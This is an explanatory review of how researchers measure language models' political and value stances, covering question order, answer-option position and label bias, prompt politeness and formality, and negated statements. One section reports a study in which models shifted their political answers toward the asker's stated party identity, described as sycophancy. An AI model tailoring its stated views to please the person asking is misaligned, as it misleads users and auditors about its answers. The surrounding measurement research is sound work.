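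The same data do show that question order affected this model's answers. In 14 of the 18 pairs, the probability of a yes to at least one question changed by more than 10 percentage points when that question came second instead of first. The data can't show whether the model was repeating itself, contrasting the two subjects or doing something else. Kang tested only one small model and doesn't claim that others behave the same way, but recommends that researchers check how spread out the probabilities are before treating them like poll results. A poll result of 57 percent summarises the answers of people who disagree, whereas a probability of 0.99 from one model contains almost no such disagreement.

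### Why one reversal is weaker evidence than many random orders

Reversing the questionnaire is a natural first check for order effects, and Hartmann and colleagues used it. Reversal puts each statement after all the ones it used to precede, but neighbouring statements remain neighbours, and on a 62-statement test, statement 31 only moves to place 32. The Political Compass Test also groups its statements by theme, and a reversal keeps each theme together.

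A test that reorders statements but keeps each theme together can miss an order effect. Sandhan and colleagues compared three orders of their personality items: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the traits in turn. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait. Reversing the grouped list could have missed this because the items would still have been grouped.

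Reversing the statements once also gives only one comparison, which mixes the effect of order with ordinary variation between runs. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, reversing the order changed the party scores less than repeating the test unchanged did, but an order effect of a few points in either direction could still exist.

Totals can also hide an effect of position. Suppose a model becomes more inclined to agree as a conversation goes on, and the increase at each position is the same for every statement. The total number of agreements would then be the same in every order, because some statement always fills each position, and the drift would show only in the answers to individual statements.

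Randomising the order deals with more of these problems. Motoki and colleagues shuffled the statements in each of their 100 rounds to keep ChatGPT from giving standardised responses and to prevent bias from context. Each statement comes before any other in about half of such rounds, so its average answer doesn't depend on one particular set of earlier statements. If researchers record the orders, they can also compare the answers to a statement when it came early and when it came late.

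Even 100 rounds cover very few of the possible orders. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a 44-item test has about 2.65 × 10⁵⁴. The effect of one statement on the next is particularly hard to estimate, because in a random order of 62 statements, one particular statement comes immediately after another only once in 62 rounds on average, or fewer than twice in 100. A researcher who suspects that a question about taxes changes the answer to one about welfare would learn more by asking the two back to back many times in each order.

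Measuring the effect of order with random orders requires a baseline. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the 44 items in their original order, in one fixed shuffled order and in 100 random orders. The average scores on the five traits didn't differ significantly, and the largest gap between the original and random orders was 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The spread of the scores was also similar, whereas a large order effect should have made it wider for the random orders than for the fixed one.

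For some models, repeating a test in the same order adds no information. At temperature zero, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B each gave identical scores on all 120 items in three runs of the test by Sandhan and colleagues. More runs in that order would probably have given much the same scores. This consistency could easily be mistaken for firm opinions, even if a different order would have changed many of the answers.

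Averaging over orders can also create a false impression. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had eight open-weight models play the respondents in an American survey about affordable housing. The survey asked about a development two miles from the respondent's home and another an eighth of a mile away, in random order. Among the 843 real respondents, support on a four-point scale was lower for the closer development, and the drop was 0.285 points larger for homeowners than for renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this difference, with 0.242 points.

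That figure is the average of two orders, which Cai and colleagues used equally often. The extra drop for homeowners was about 0.06 points when the nearby development came first and about 0.43 when it came second, a difference of 0.367. Neither result was close to the human one. For the real respondents, the difference between the orders was only 0.036 and could easily have been chance, but Cai and colleagues didn't directly test whether the model was more sensitive to order than people were.

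Questions asked before the main ones can also change a model's answers. When the researchers added the survey's ten opening questions and eight true-or-false questions about housing, Qwen's overall drop in support for the nearby development changed by 0.289 points. The gap between homeowners and renters did not clearly change, so checking only that gap would have missed the effect.

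## The order and labels of the answer options

In 2023, Hartmann and colleagues tested the order of the statements but not the order of the answers. A forced-choice prompt lists the permitted answers in some order, usually each labelled with a letter or number. A model can favour a particular place or label regardless of what the statement says. On a political questionnaire, each place and label stands for an opinion, so the scoring can turn this preference into a political position.

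### How a preference for "A" becomes an opinion

When a prompt asks a model to answer with a letter, the probability of each letter can depend on more than what the answers mean. Debevc and colleagues distinguish a preference for a position, such as the first answer, from a preference for a label, such as "A". In an ordinary list, A always comes first, so both preferences produce the same answers.

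A preference for one label can decide the answer when a model is nearly undecided, but it hardly matters when the content of the statement clearly favours one answer. A simplified calculation shows this. Suppose a model's raw scores for "agree" and "disagree" are equal, except that the label A adds one point to the answer beside it. The formula for next-token probabilities then gives answer A 73 percent, so the model seems to agree when "agree" is A and to disagree when "disagree" is A. Now suppose the content of the statement favours "agree" by three points. "Agree" then gets 98 percent as A and 88 percent as B, so it wins either way.

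### An authoritarian score from always choosing the first answer

The first answer option on the Political Compass Test is "strongly disagree". Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always chooses it scores about (0.0, +4.36), which is central on the economic axis and well into the authoritarian half of the social axis. A reader who saw only these coordinates would take them for a political profile, even though the model's answers did not depend on the statements.

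Debevc and colleagues attribute the result to the number of social statements, which is more than twice the number of economic ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because each economic statement carries more weight on average. The 18 economic statements have an average range of 1.11 points and the 43 social statements have an average range of 0.47, so the total is about 20 points on both axes.

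The direction of the statements matters more. Agreement moves the economic score to the right on nine statements and to the left on the other nine, so giving the same answer to all 18 cancels out. The 43 social statements split 31 to 12, so the same answer to all of them leaves 19 uncancelled. Each of those 19 moves the score in the same direction by about half of 0.47 points, for a total of roughly 4.5 points, close to the reported 4.36.

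In the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat, where the first answer is "agree", the same habit would instead make a model look fairly close to the Greens.

### Four versions of the answer list

To remove such effects, Debevc and colleagues use four versions of the list, reversing the answer texts, the labels, both or neither. The table shows how three models that ignore the statements would score on the social axis. The score of −4.36 for "strongly agree" follows from Debevc and colleagues' result that the first two models' scores average zero.

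| Version | Answer list | Always chooses the first answer | Always chooses label A | Always chooses "strongly agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A strongly disagree, B disagree, C agree, D strongly agree | +4.36 | +4.36 | −4.36 |
| Texts reversed | A strongly agree, B agree, C disagree, D strongly disagree | −4.36 | −4.36 | −4.36 |
| Labels reversed | D strongly disagree, C disagree, B agree, A strongly agree | +4.36 | −4.36 | −4.36 |
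| Both reversed | D strongly agree, C agree, B disagree, A strongly disagree | −4.36 | +4.36 | −4.36 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | −4.36 |

For these simple models, the first two versions would be enough to bring the average back to zero. They wouldn't show whether the model was following the position or the label, since both change together, but the other two versions separate them. The choice matters for anyone who can run only two versions. Comparing the standard list with the fully reversed one would miss a preference for the letter A, because the model would choose "strongly disagree" both times and appear consistent.

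Using each version equally often, an example of counterbalancing, removes the false authoritarian score but doesn't reveal a hidden opinion. For example, the most likely answer from Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, was one of the two "strongly" options on 79 percent of the economic statements, but those answers leaned left no more often than chance would predict. The model scored near the centre because its strong answers had no consistent direction.

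The version of the list had a statistically significant effect on both axes in the seven larger models, but with 5,400 configurations per model, even a tiny effect would be significant. Debevc and colleagues judged the list's effect smaller than the effects of language and of the wording of the instruction.

### Why a model that always agrees keeps its score

The last column of the table doesn't change because a model that always chooses "strongly agree" chooses it for its wording, wherever it appears. This is acquiescence, and rearranging the answers can't cancel it. In the standard list, it looks the same as a preference for the last answer. Reversing the answer texts distinguishes the two, because a model that chooses the last answer for its position would switch to "strongly disagree".

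Removing the effect of acquiescence requires statements that point in opposite political directions, in equal numbers or with equal weight. Debevc and colleagues weight the two directions equally when they count how many answers point in a given direction. If a model gave the same answer to every statement, its answers would point in the same direction on 31 of the 43 social statements, or 72 percent, which could look like a fairly consistent opinion. The researchers therefore calculate the share separately for the 31 statements and the other 12, and average the two. Such a model then gets 100 percent on one group and zero on the other, for an average of 50 percent, the same as chance. The correction applies only to the count of answers, so the Political Compass coordinates keep the imbalance.

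### How much the order changes real answers

The largest reported effects come from questions about social values rather than from a political test. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey and changed the questions or answer options in ten ways. They asked each version 25 times and collected 167,400 individual answers, which they call "interviews".

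The researchers expected the models to favour answers near the top of the list, as people often do when they read a questionnaire, though people who hear the answers read aloud tend to favour later ones. Instead, all nine models chose the original first answer more often when it came last. The number of such choices rose by 2,027 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and by 5 to 189 percent for the other eight models.

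A percentage increase like this doesn't show the size of the change unless the starting number is known. Each model gave 1,550 answers per version. If a model had originally chosen the first answer 20 times, an increase of 2,027 percent would bring that to about 425, or from 1 percent of its answers to 27 percent, which would still be a large change.

The reversal also moved "don't know" from the bottom of the list to the top, so a model that favoured the last place would switch from "don't know" to "very important", not from one opinion to its opposite. The question still named the answers in their original order. Each number moved with its text, so "very important" was still number 1 when it came last, and a model that always replied "1" would have passed the check.

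Rupprecht and colleagues also counted the questions on which a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution after the reversal. The distributions matched on 69 percent of the questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and none for Llama 3.2 1B. Larger models were generally more stable, but this measure exaggerates the difference because the smaller models also varied more when the prompt stayed the same. Two sets of 25 answers to the same prompt would often have differed too.

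*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of the options can shift a model's average answer. The researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a small model, 193 World Values Survey questions while it played members of different groups, such as liberals, Germans or old people. They reversed the order of the options in half of the samples, then converted all answers back to the same scale from 0 to 1. For the liberal role, the average was 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed one. The differences averaged about 0.20 across the groups, always towards the options listed later.

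On a four-point scale, 0.20 is a little over half a step. Versions of the model with extra training on Reddit posts from each group shifted by between 0.13 and 0.30. Because the effect appeared with every method of making the model represent a group, Williams and colleagues attribute it to the underlying model and suggest that the model's small size may be one reason. They kept the half-and-half design for their main results, which puts the liberal average at 0.37, midway between the averages for the two orders and about 0.11 from each.

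The software package in *QSTN* (2025) automates such checks. It can reverse or shuffle the answer options and change their labels, for example from A, B, C to 1, 2, 3 or i, ii, iii.

### Why one benchmark found almost no effect

Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, tested 17 models with 15 questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes. Their main measure is the share of answers on the authoritarian side of the scale. When the models had to choose a listed answer, reversing the order of the answers raised the average share by 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −6 to 13. When the models could write out their reasoning and other models then rated the replies, reversing the order lowered the share by 3 points. Einwiller and colleagues conclude that the order of the answers had no significant effect in these experiments.

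These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the three groups of researchers measured different things. A switch from "agree" to "strongly agree" changes the counts of those two answers and the average, but not the share of authoritarian answers, since both fall on the same side.

The wording of the questionnaires can also hide an effect of answer order. Eleven of the 15 include both statements on which agreement is authoritarian and statements on which disagreement is. Suppose a questionnaire has ten of each, and a model always chooses the last answer. The model gives authoritarian answers to the ten statements of the first kind if "strongly agree" is last, and to the ten of the second kind if "strongly disagree" is last. Its authoritarian share is 50 percent both times, even though reversing the list reversed all 20 answers. The nine-to-nine split on the economic axis of the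 Political Compass Test hides a fixed choice in the same way.

Opposite shifts in different models can also cancel out in the average, though Einwiller and colleagues give some evidence against large shifts of this kind. For listed answers, the correlation across models between the shares in the two orders was 0.93, so models with high shares in one order usually had high shares in the other. For written replies, the correlation was 0.73. It may be lower partly because the rating models recognised only 38 percent of the authoritarian replies in a test against human ratings.

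The choice of models probably matters too. The benchmark includes newer systems such as GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while Rupprecht and colleagues used mostly small models from 2024 and earlier. But the questionnaires and measures also differ, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, comes from newer models. The figure of 0.03 supports the benchmark's overall averages, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular model would give the same answer to a particular statement.

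### When training changes which option a model chooses

Option order also affects claims about where a model's opinions come from. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned to continue text. They took American survey questions where the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained models on reworded versions of some of these questions, varying the share of Democratic answers from 0 to 100 percent.

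The agreement score is the number of answers that match the Democratic majority, divided by the number that match either party's majority. A score of 0.5 means the model's answers match each party equally often. On the questions covered in training, the models became more one-sided than their training data. After the simplest form of training, in which the model imitates example answers, the Llama 3.1 8B versions scored from 0.00 to 0.99.

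The training also teaches the models to answer with an option number, so a model can learn either the opinion or only the number. Suppose option 1 is "more regulation", option 2 is "less regulation", and every training example answers "2". One model may learn to favour less regulation, while another learns only to answer this question with "2". They give the same answer until a researcher swaps the option texts but leaves the numbers in place. The first model still chooses less regulation, but the second now chooses more regulation, which reverses the measured effect of its training.

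Training changed both models' answers, but it changed only the first model's stance. Comparing each model with its untrained version wouldn't reveal this difference, because that comparison removes only the preferences for certain numbers that existed before training.

Liu and colleagues have some evidence that the models learned more than option numbers. The models' scores also moved towards the majority view in the training data on questions that the training didn't cover, though by less. Remembering the option number for one question can't explain a shift on another. A general preference for one number could still contribute to the shift if one party's answers tend to have that number.

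Testing both orders lets researchers estimate the two effects separately. If the change in stance, *c*, and the change in option preference, *o*, add up, the measured effect of training is *c* + *o* in the original order and *c* − *o* in the reversed order. For example, if training raises the agreement score by 0.20 in the original order but lowers it by 0.10 in the reversed order, then *c* is (0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.05 and *o* is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. Three quarters of the apparent change in opinion in the original order would then come from the change in option preference.

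## Politeness and formality in the prompt

The 2023 ChatGPT study tested "formality" by adding "please respond" and "thank you" to the prompt, which changed the Greens' score no more than repeating the original prompt did. But formality can mean three different things, and a prompt can change one without changing the others.

### Courtesy, register and forms of address

Politeness markers are words that soften a request or show consideration. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), which classifies prompts by type, counts a prompt as polite if it contains expressions such as "please", "could you", "thank you" or "hello". The scoring guide in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) also treats "please" as a softener, especially in the middle of a sentence, but counts it as a sign of impoliteness when it opens a command.

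Register is how formal the vocabulary and grammar are. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measures it with features such as word length, words of Latin origin and nouns ending in "-tion" or "-ment". A prompt can be formal without being especially courteous, as in "Indicate your position on the proposition", or courteous but casual, as in "hey, could you tell me what you reckon? thanks!" The rewriting instructions in *Out of Style* (2025), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, separate courtesy from formality by specifying polite queries without "overly formal constructions".

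In some languages, grammar forces a speaker to choose a level of formality. *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models* (2022) gives the German example "Woher kommen Sie?" (formal) and "Woher kommst du?" (informal), which both mean "Where are you from?" Japanese marks the difference in the verb, so "Dō omoimasu ka?" is a polite way to ask "What do you think?" and "Dō omou?" is a casual one. English "you" doesn't mark formality, so a translator working from English has to choose. The Spanish prompt in the 2023 study used the formal "puede".

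### How tone could change a stance

The simplest way a more polite prompt can change a model's measured opinion is by changing the task. "Could you tell me what you honestly think?" is more polite than "Rate this statement", but it also asks for a personal view instead of a rating. If the model's stance changes, politeness may not be the cause.

Tone can also suggest who is asking. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B associated dialect speakers with words such as "relaxed" and "informal", and speakers of standard German with "organized" and "meticulous". A model that adapts its answers to its reader could therefore answer the same question differently in a casual prompt than in a formal one.

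The tone of a prompt could make a model more or less likely to hedge, refuse or agree. If thanking a model made it more likely to agree with statements regardless of their content, its political views could appear to shift on a questionnaire whose statements mostly lean one way.

Politeness in a prompt affects what models write. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite each of 15,961 real prompts, switching the prompt's tone between polite and non-polite. The polite versions produced replies about 14 tokens shorter, a small difference for replies of nearly 500 tokens. This result concerns reply length rather than opinion.

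### Experiments on accuracy and quality

Most politeness experiments use questions with known answers. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Rude prompts often lowered performance, and excessive flattery didn't necessarily improve it.

GPT-4 didn't fit this pattern well. According to *Mind Your Tone* (2026), its accuracy in that study was 76.5 percent at the rudest level and 75.8 percent at the politest. The lowest and highest figures, 73.9 and 79.1 percent, came from neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale. If politeness drove accuracy, neighbouring levels should have given similar results, so chance or some other difference in wording probably mattered more than politeness.

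Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Mind Your Tone*, got the opposite result. They asked ChatGPT-4o 50 questions, each in five tones, and accuracy rose from 80.8 percent with very polite prompts to 84.8 percent with very rude ones, a difference of two answers.

Larger tests have found smaller effects from tone. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 570 questions ten times in each tone. GPT-4o averaged 88.5 percent with very polite prompts and 88.6 percent with sycophantic ones, a much smaller difference than the spread among the ten very polite runs, which ranged from 87.7 to 89.8 percent. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found mostly insignificant differences for GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and these shrank further when the researchers combined subjects. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), GPT-4o's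 accuracy on some individual questions differed noticeably between "Please" and "I order", but the differences disappeared across all the questions combined.

The most elaborate of these experiments, in *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), measures the quality of the replies. It uses a collection of prompts called PLUM, written in five styles and three languages (English, Hindi and Spanish), with 100 prompts for each combination of style and language. The styles are friendly ("Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?"), deferential ("I am sorry to bother you, but…"), a plain command and two kinds of rudeness. The researchers sent every prompt to five models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, once after a polite conversation, once after a rude one and once with no earlier conversation, which produced 22,500 replies. Software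 scored each reply on eight qualities, such as coherence, readability and lack of toxicity, and averaged the scores into one number from 0 to 1.

Mehta and colleagues report that polite prompts improve quality by up to 11 percent, but their statistical tests support a narrower claim. The style of the prompt had a significant effect only in Spanish, where one of the rude styles scored 0.068 points higher than the friendly one. Averaged over the five models, the published English scores are 0.595 for friendly prompts, the lowest of any style, and 0.628 for plain commands, though style had no significant effect in English. The earlier conversation did have a significant effect in English, with quality 0.030 points higher after a polite conversation than after a rude one. In Hindi, neither the style of the prompt nor the earlier conversation had a significant effect.

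None of the eight scores measures which side of an issue a reply takes. A reply in favour of a wealth tax and one against it could be equally coherent, readable and free of toxicity. Accuracy results have a similar limit, since a tone that makes a model more careless moves it away from the correct answer, and political statements have no correct answer.

The accuracy results could also understate how much tone changes models' answers to opinion questions. Tone is unlikely to change a factual answer that a model gives with high probability, but it could switch an opinion answer from "agree" to "disagree" when the two are almost equally likely. As with accuracy scores, a stable total on an opinion test, such as a party score, can hide changes to individual answers.

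### The few experiments on opinions

There is little direct evidence on how a prompt's tone affects the stance a model expresses. The closest experiment since 2025 concerns social values rather than party politics, and it changes more than tone. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models ten survey questions on subjects such as abortion, religion and national pride, using ten prompts in each of three tones, which they labelled standard, friendly and combative. They converted the answers into a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on one axis from survival to self-expression values and another from traditional to secular values.

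A change of tone moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11 map units and Mistral-7B by at most 2.41, which is comparable to the gap between some countries. The standard prompts describe the model as a person "responding to the following survey question". A typical friendly prompt includes "Please take a moment to share your honest thoughts", and a typical combative one contains an instruction to answer "directly and decisively". However, the combative prompts are instructions to be frank and are not rude.

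On average, the friendly and combative prompts both moved the models towards self-expression and secular values. This also suggests that warmth didn't cause the shifts, because if it had, hostility should have moved the models the other way or not at all. Both sets of prompts use words such as "honest" and "genuine", so the request for a sincere personal view is a likelier cause.

Mistral-7B shifted the most, but part of that shift may reflect which prompts it answered. It gave a usable answer to only 18 of the 30 prompts on abortion and 18 of the 30 on the importance of God. Nguyen and Ahmad counted refusals separately and left two models off the map because of them. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions.

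Making a prompt more formal can also change its format, which may have a larger effect than the wording. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines. They compared a casual prompt with a formal one that also replaced the sentences describing each person with a list. On the question about federal oversight, the full rewrite raised GPT-5.4-mini's score for agreement with the real answers by 0.125, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the researchers tested the two changes separately, the list accounted for 0.102 of this increase and the formal wording for 0.023, which they could not distinguish from zero.

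The one clear effect of formal wording was to move Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall distribution of predictions on the same question further from the distribution of people's real answers, by an average of 0.137 points on a three-point scale. But the formal wording also switched from "you" to the third person and introduced the question differently, so formality may not be the cause. The models were also predicting other people's answers rather than giving their own.

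For forms of address, there seems to be no published experiment that changes only *du* to *Sie* and records political stances.

### When the asker states a political identity

Social cues can greatly change political scores when they indicate the asker's politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models political questions with and without an opening sentence about the asker. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat".

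The study used 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, taken from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. When the prompt had no opening sentence describing the asker, each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. This share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the asker was conservative and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the asker was progressive. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 when the asker was conservative, a much larger change than the variation between repeated runs.

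The two opening sentences have the same grammar and level of courtesy and differ only in the stated identity, so politeness does not explain the effect. The models also did not react to every introduction. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share of answers closer to Democrats stayed within five points of the original.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models adapt to what they expect the asker to want. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the asker was hoping for. When the prompt didn't state the asker's identity, the models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the progressive asker and 19 percent for the conservative one. When asked who was probably asking the question, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies.

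The models might instead read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right. But the same pattern would appear if every model followed the instruction and ended up in roughly the same place.

A declared party identity is a much stronger signal of a user's politics than "please". In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models short biographies of the user and found that stated ideology shifted the answers much more than race, gender, age or education did. Courtesy presumably reveals even less about someone's politics than those traits do, so any effect it has by suggesting who is asking is likely to be small.

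### A clean test on one statement

A clean test keeps the instruction and the statement identical and adds only a marker of politeness or formality. Suppose the instruction is "Rate the following statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Answer with one digit." The marker goes between it and the statement about vaccination certificates. Any extra sentence might change the answer, so each marker should be compared with a neutral filler of the same length in the same place.

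| Level | Marker | Neutral filler |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly polite | Thank you. | Next item. |
| Mildly polite | Many thanks. | Item below. |
| Very polite | Thank you very much for your help. | The statement is on the next line. |
| Very polite | I really appreciate your time and patience. | This questionnaire has one statement per page. |
| Rude | Hurry up. | New item. |
| Rude | Stop wasting my time with your nonsense. | Each statement comes with the same scale. |

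Both versions in each pair have the same number of words, but a model reads tokens, so the researcher should check the lengths with that model's tokenizer. Alavi and colleagues let their polite and non-polite prompts differ by up to five tokens and adjusted for length in the analysis.

The effect of a marker is the average answer with it minus the average answer with its filler. Suppose the instruction alone gives an average of 5.5 and adding "Thank you very much for your help" gives 5.2. If the filler also gives 5.2, the extra sentence lowered the average and the gratitude had no effect. If the filler gives 5.5, gratitude may have mattered, but then the other very polite marker should have a similar effect. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something specific to the thank-you sentence.

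Thirty replies per version would be too few to detect a difference of 0.3. If answers vary as much as in the earlier example (18 sixes, nine fives and three fours), two averages of 30 replies can differ by 0.34 through chance alone. With 200 replies each, that margin shrinks to about 0.13.

Refusals need to be counted separately, because leaving them out can shift the average even when no answer changes from one rating to another. Suppose the model gives 120 sixes and 80 fours with the filler, an average of 5.2. With the polite marker, it gives the same 120 sixes but refuses in 40 of the cases where it had answered four. The average of the remaining 160 answers is 5.5, so the model appears more favourable to certificates even though it agreed no more often.

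The same design works for forms of address. In German, the researcher can compare "Bewerten Sie die folgende Aussage" with "Bewerte die folgende Aussage", which give the same instruction formally and informally. Register is harder to vary because a casual version has to replace whole words. It is safest to rewrite only the instruction and leave the political statement untouched, because changing the statement's wording can change the model's answer. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", seven open-weight models changed sides in 16.9 percent of pairs and three closed models in 4.2 percent.

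## Negated and reversed statements

Model B in the vaccination example ignored the statement and answered 6 every time, so it passed the reordering, politeness and translation checks but failed both reversals. A model that responds to the topic can still fail a reversal by overlooking the "not". If it reads "should not be able to request a certificate" as "should be able to", it gives both versions the same answer. Negation is the most demanding check because the model has to respond to both the subject of the statement and a short word that reverses its meaning. A failure alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the whole statement or only the "not".

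### Separating stance from agreement bias

Suppose a model's answer, on the scale from −1 to +1, is the sum of its stance *s* and a fixed tendency to agree, *b*. Negating the statement reverses the stance but leaves the tendency as it was:

answer to the original = *s* + *b*

answer to the negation = −*s* + *b*

If a model scores +0.6 on a statement and +0.2 on its negation, its stance is half the difference, (0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.2, and its bias is half the sum, (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. A researcher who used only the original statement would report a stance of 0.6, three times too large. Using only the negation and reversing its score would give −0.2, which is mild opposition.

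This calculation assumes that the negation is an exact opposite, so that the stance changes sign but keeps its strength. It also assumes that the tendency to agree is equally strong for both versions, and that neither answer reaches the end of the scale. A model with a stance of 0.8 and a bias of 0.4 would score 1.2 on the original, but if the scale stops at 1, its answers would be 1 and −0.4, and the calculation would give a stance of 0.7 and a bias of 0.3. Both answers must also be averaged over enough replies to make random variation negligible.

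One pair of answers can't test these assumptions, because some combination of stance and bias will fit any two scores. Comparing pairs across many policies can at least reveal whether a model overlooks the word "not". A model that misses it might score +0.6 on both versions of a policy it supports, which the calculation turns into a stance of 0 and a bias of +0.6. On a policy it opposes, it might score −0.6 twice, for a bias of −0.6. This apparent bias changes sign with the model's opinion, which a real tendency to agree would not do.

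Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the same idea for any scale with midpoint *m*:

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *x* is the answer, *θ* is the respondent's true position, *ε* is noise, and *k* is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. They applied it to a 300-item personality questionnaire, in which "I worry about things" has reversed counterparts such as "I keep my cool". They gave 56 models each item in a new conversation and compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

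People who agreed more with the ordinary items agreed less with the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 on the five traits. For the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with the ordinary items also tended to agree more with the reversed ones. The researchers calculated that response bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people.

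Those percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 81 percent of any one model's answer is bias. If all 56 models had nearly the same personality, even a modest bias would account for most of the differences between them. But Meyer and colleagues also found large biases in individual models. Five gave the same number to every item. Proprietary models, such as those in the GPT-5.4 family, were less biased than open ones but still more biased than the average person.

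Overlooked negations can't explain much of this, because the correlations hardly changed when the researchers left out every reversed item that contained a negation. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so *b* can be negative and "acquiescence" isn't the right name for all of it. An earlier test on three models, summarised in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), found only a bias towards agreement, of up to 1.5 scale points. Both results come from personality items, and political statements may produce biases of a different size.

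### When rejecting both versions makes sense

*The politics of AI*, from the American think tank Brookings, describes tests from April 2023 in which ChatGPT judged pairs of opposed political statements, each in a new chat. One pair was "The U.S. should intervene abroad to promote democracy" and the same statement with "should not". ChatGPT answered "Not support" to both, which Brookings counted as inconsistent.

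A person who thinks a government may intervene but doesn't have to could coherently reject both "the government should intervene" and "the government should not intervene." "Should" expresses a duty to act, and "should not" normally expresses a duty to refrain, which is stronger than the absence of a duty to act.

| View | "The state should do this" | "The state should not do this" |
|---|---|---|
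| The state has a duty to act | Agree | Disagree |
| The state has a duty not to act | Disagree | Agree |
| The state is free to choose | Disagree | Disagree |

No view in the table leads to agreement with both statements, so agreeing with both is much better evidence of inconsistency than rejecting both. A flip rate counts the two equally. The stance-and-bias calculation has the same weakness. A model that scores −0.6 on both versions gets a stance of 0 and a bias of −0.6, even if it is only expressing the view in the last row.

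A stricter negation would be "It is not the case that the state should do this", which someone with that view would accept. But this sentence is clumsy, and its unusual wording might by itself change a model's answer.

In some pairs, one of the two statements must be true. Stand-your-ground gun laws either benefit society or do not, yet ChatGPT also answered "Not support" to both statements. The wording of the instruction may explain this. Brookings told ChatGPT to consider only facts and to indicate whether they supported the statement, so "Not support" is a defensible answer to both if the evidence on gun laws is inconclusive. The contradiction would have been harder to explain if Brookings had simply told ChatGPT to agree or disagree.

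People can also reject both of two semantic opposites, since a policy can be neither good nor bad. "Allow" and "forbid" are closer to exact opposites, but fewer people agree to forbid something than refuse to allow it, because "forbid" sounds harsher. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) describes an American experiment from the 1940s in which 54 percent of respondents said that public speeches against democracy should be forbidden. When another group was asked whether to allow such speeches, 75 percent said no.

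The researchers then ran a much larger experiment on a voting advice application for the 2014 local elections in Utrecht. They randomly gave 31,112 users a positive or a negative version of 16 statements. Ten of the negative versions contained an explicit negation such as "not", and the other six used an opposite, such as "banned" instead of "allowed".

After the researchers reversed the scores for the negative versions, the averages on a five-point scale were 2.98 for positive statements and 3.00 for those with an explicit negation. For the word pairs, they were 3.03 and 3.08. The stance-and-bias arithmetic gives agreement biases of −0.01 and −0.025 points, so on average these voters hardly leaned towards agreeing or disagreeing. The wording had the largest effect on users with less education and less interest in politics. Because each user answered only one version of a statement, the experiment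 can't show how many would have contradicted themselves.

### Negation in the 2024 study of European party statements

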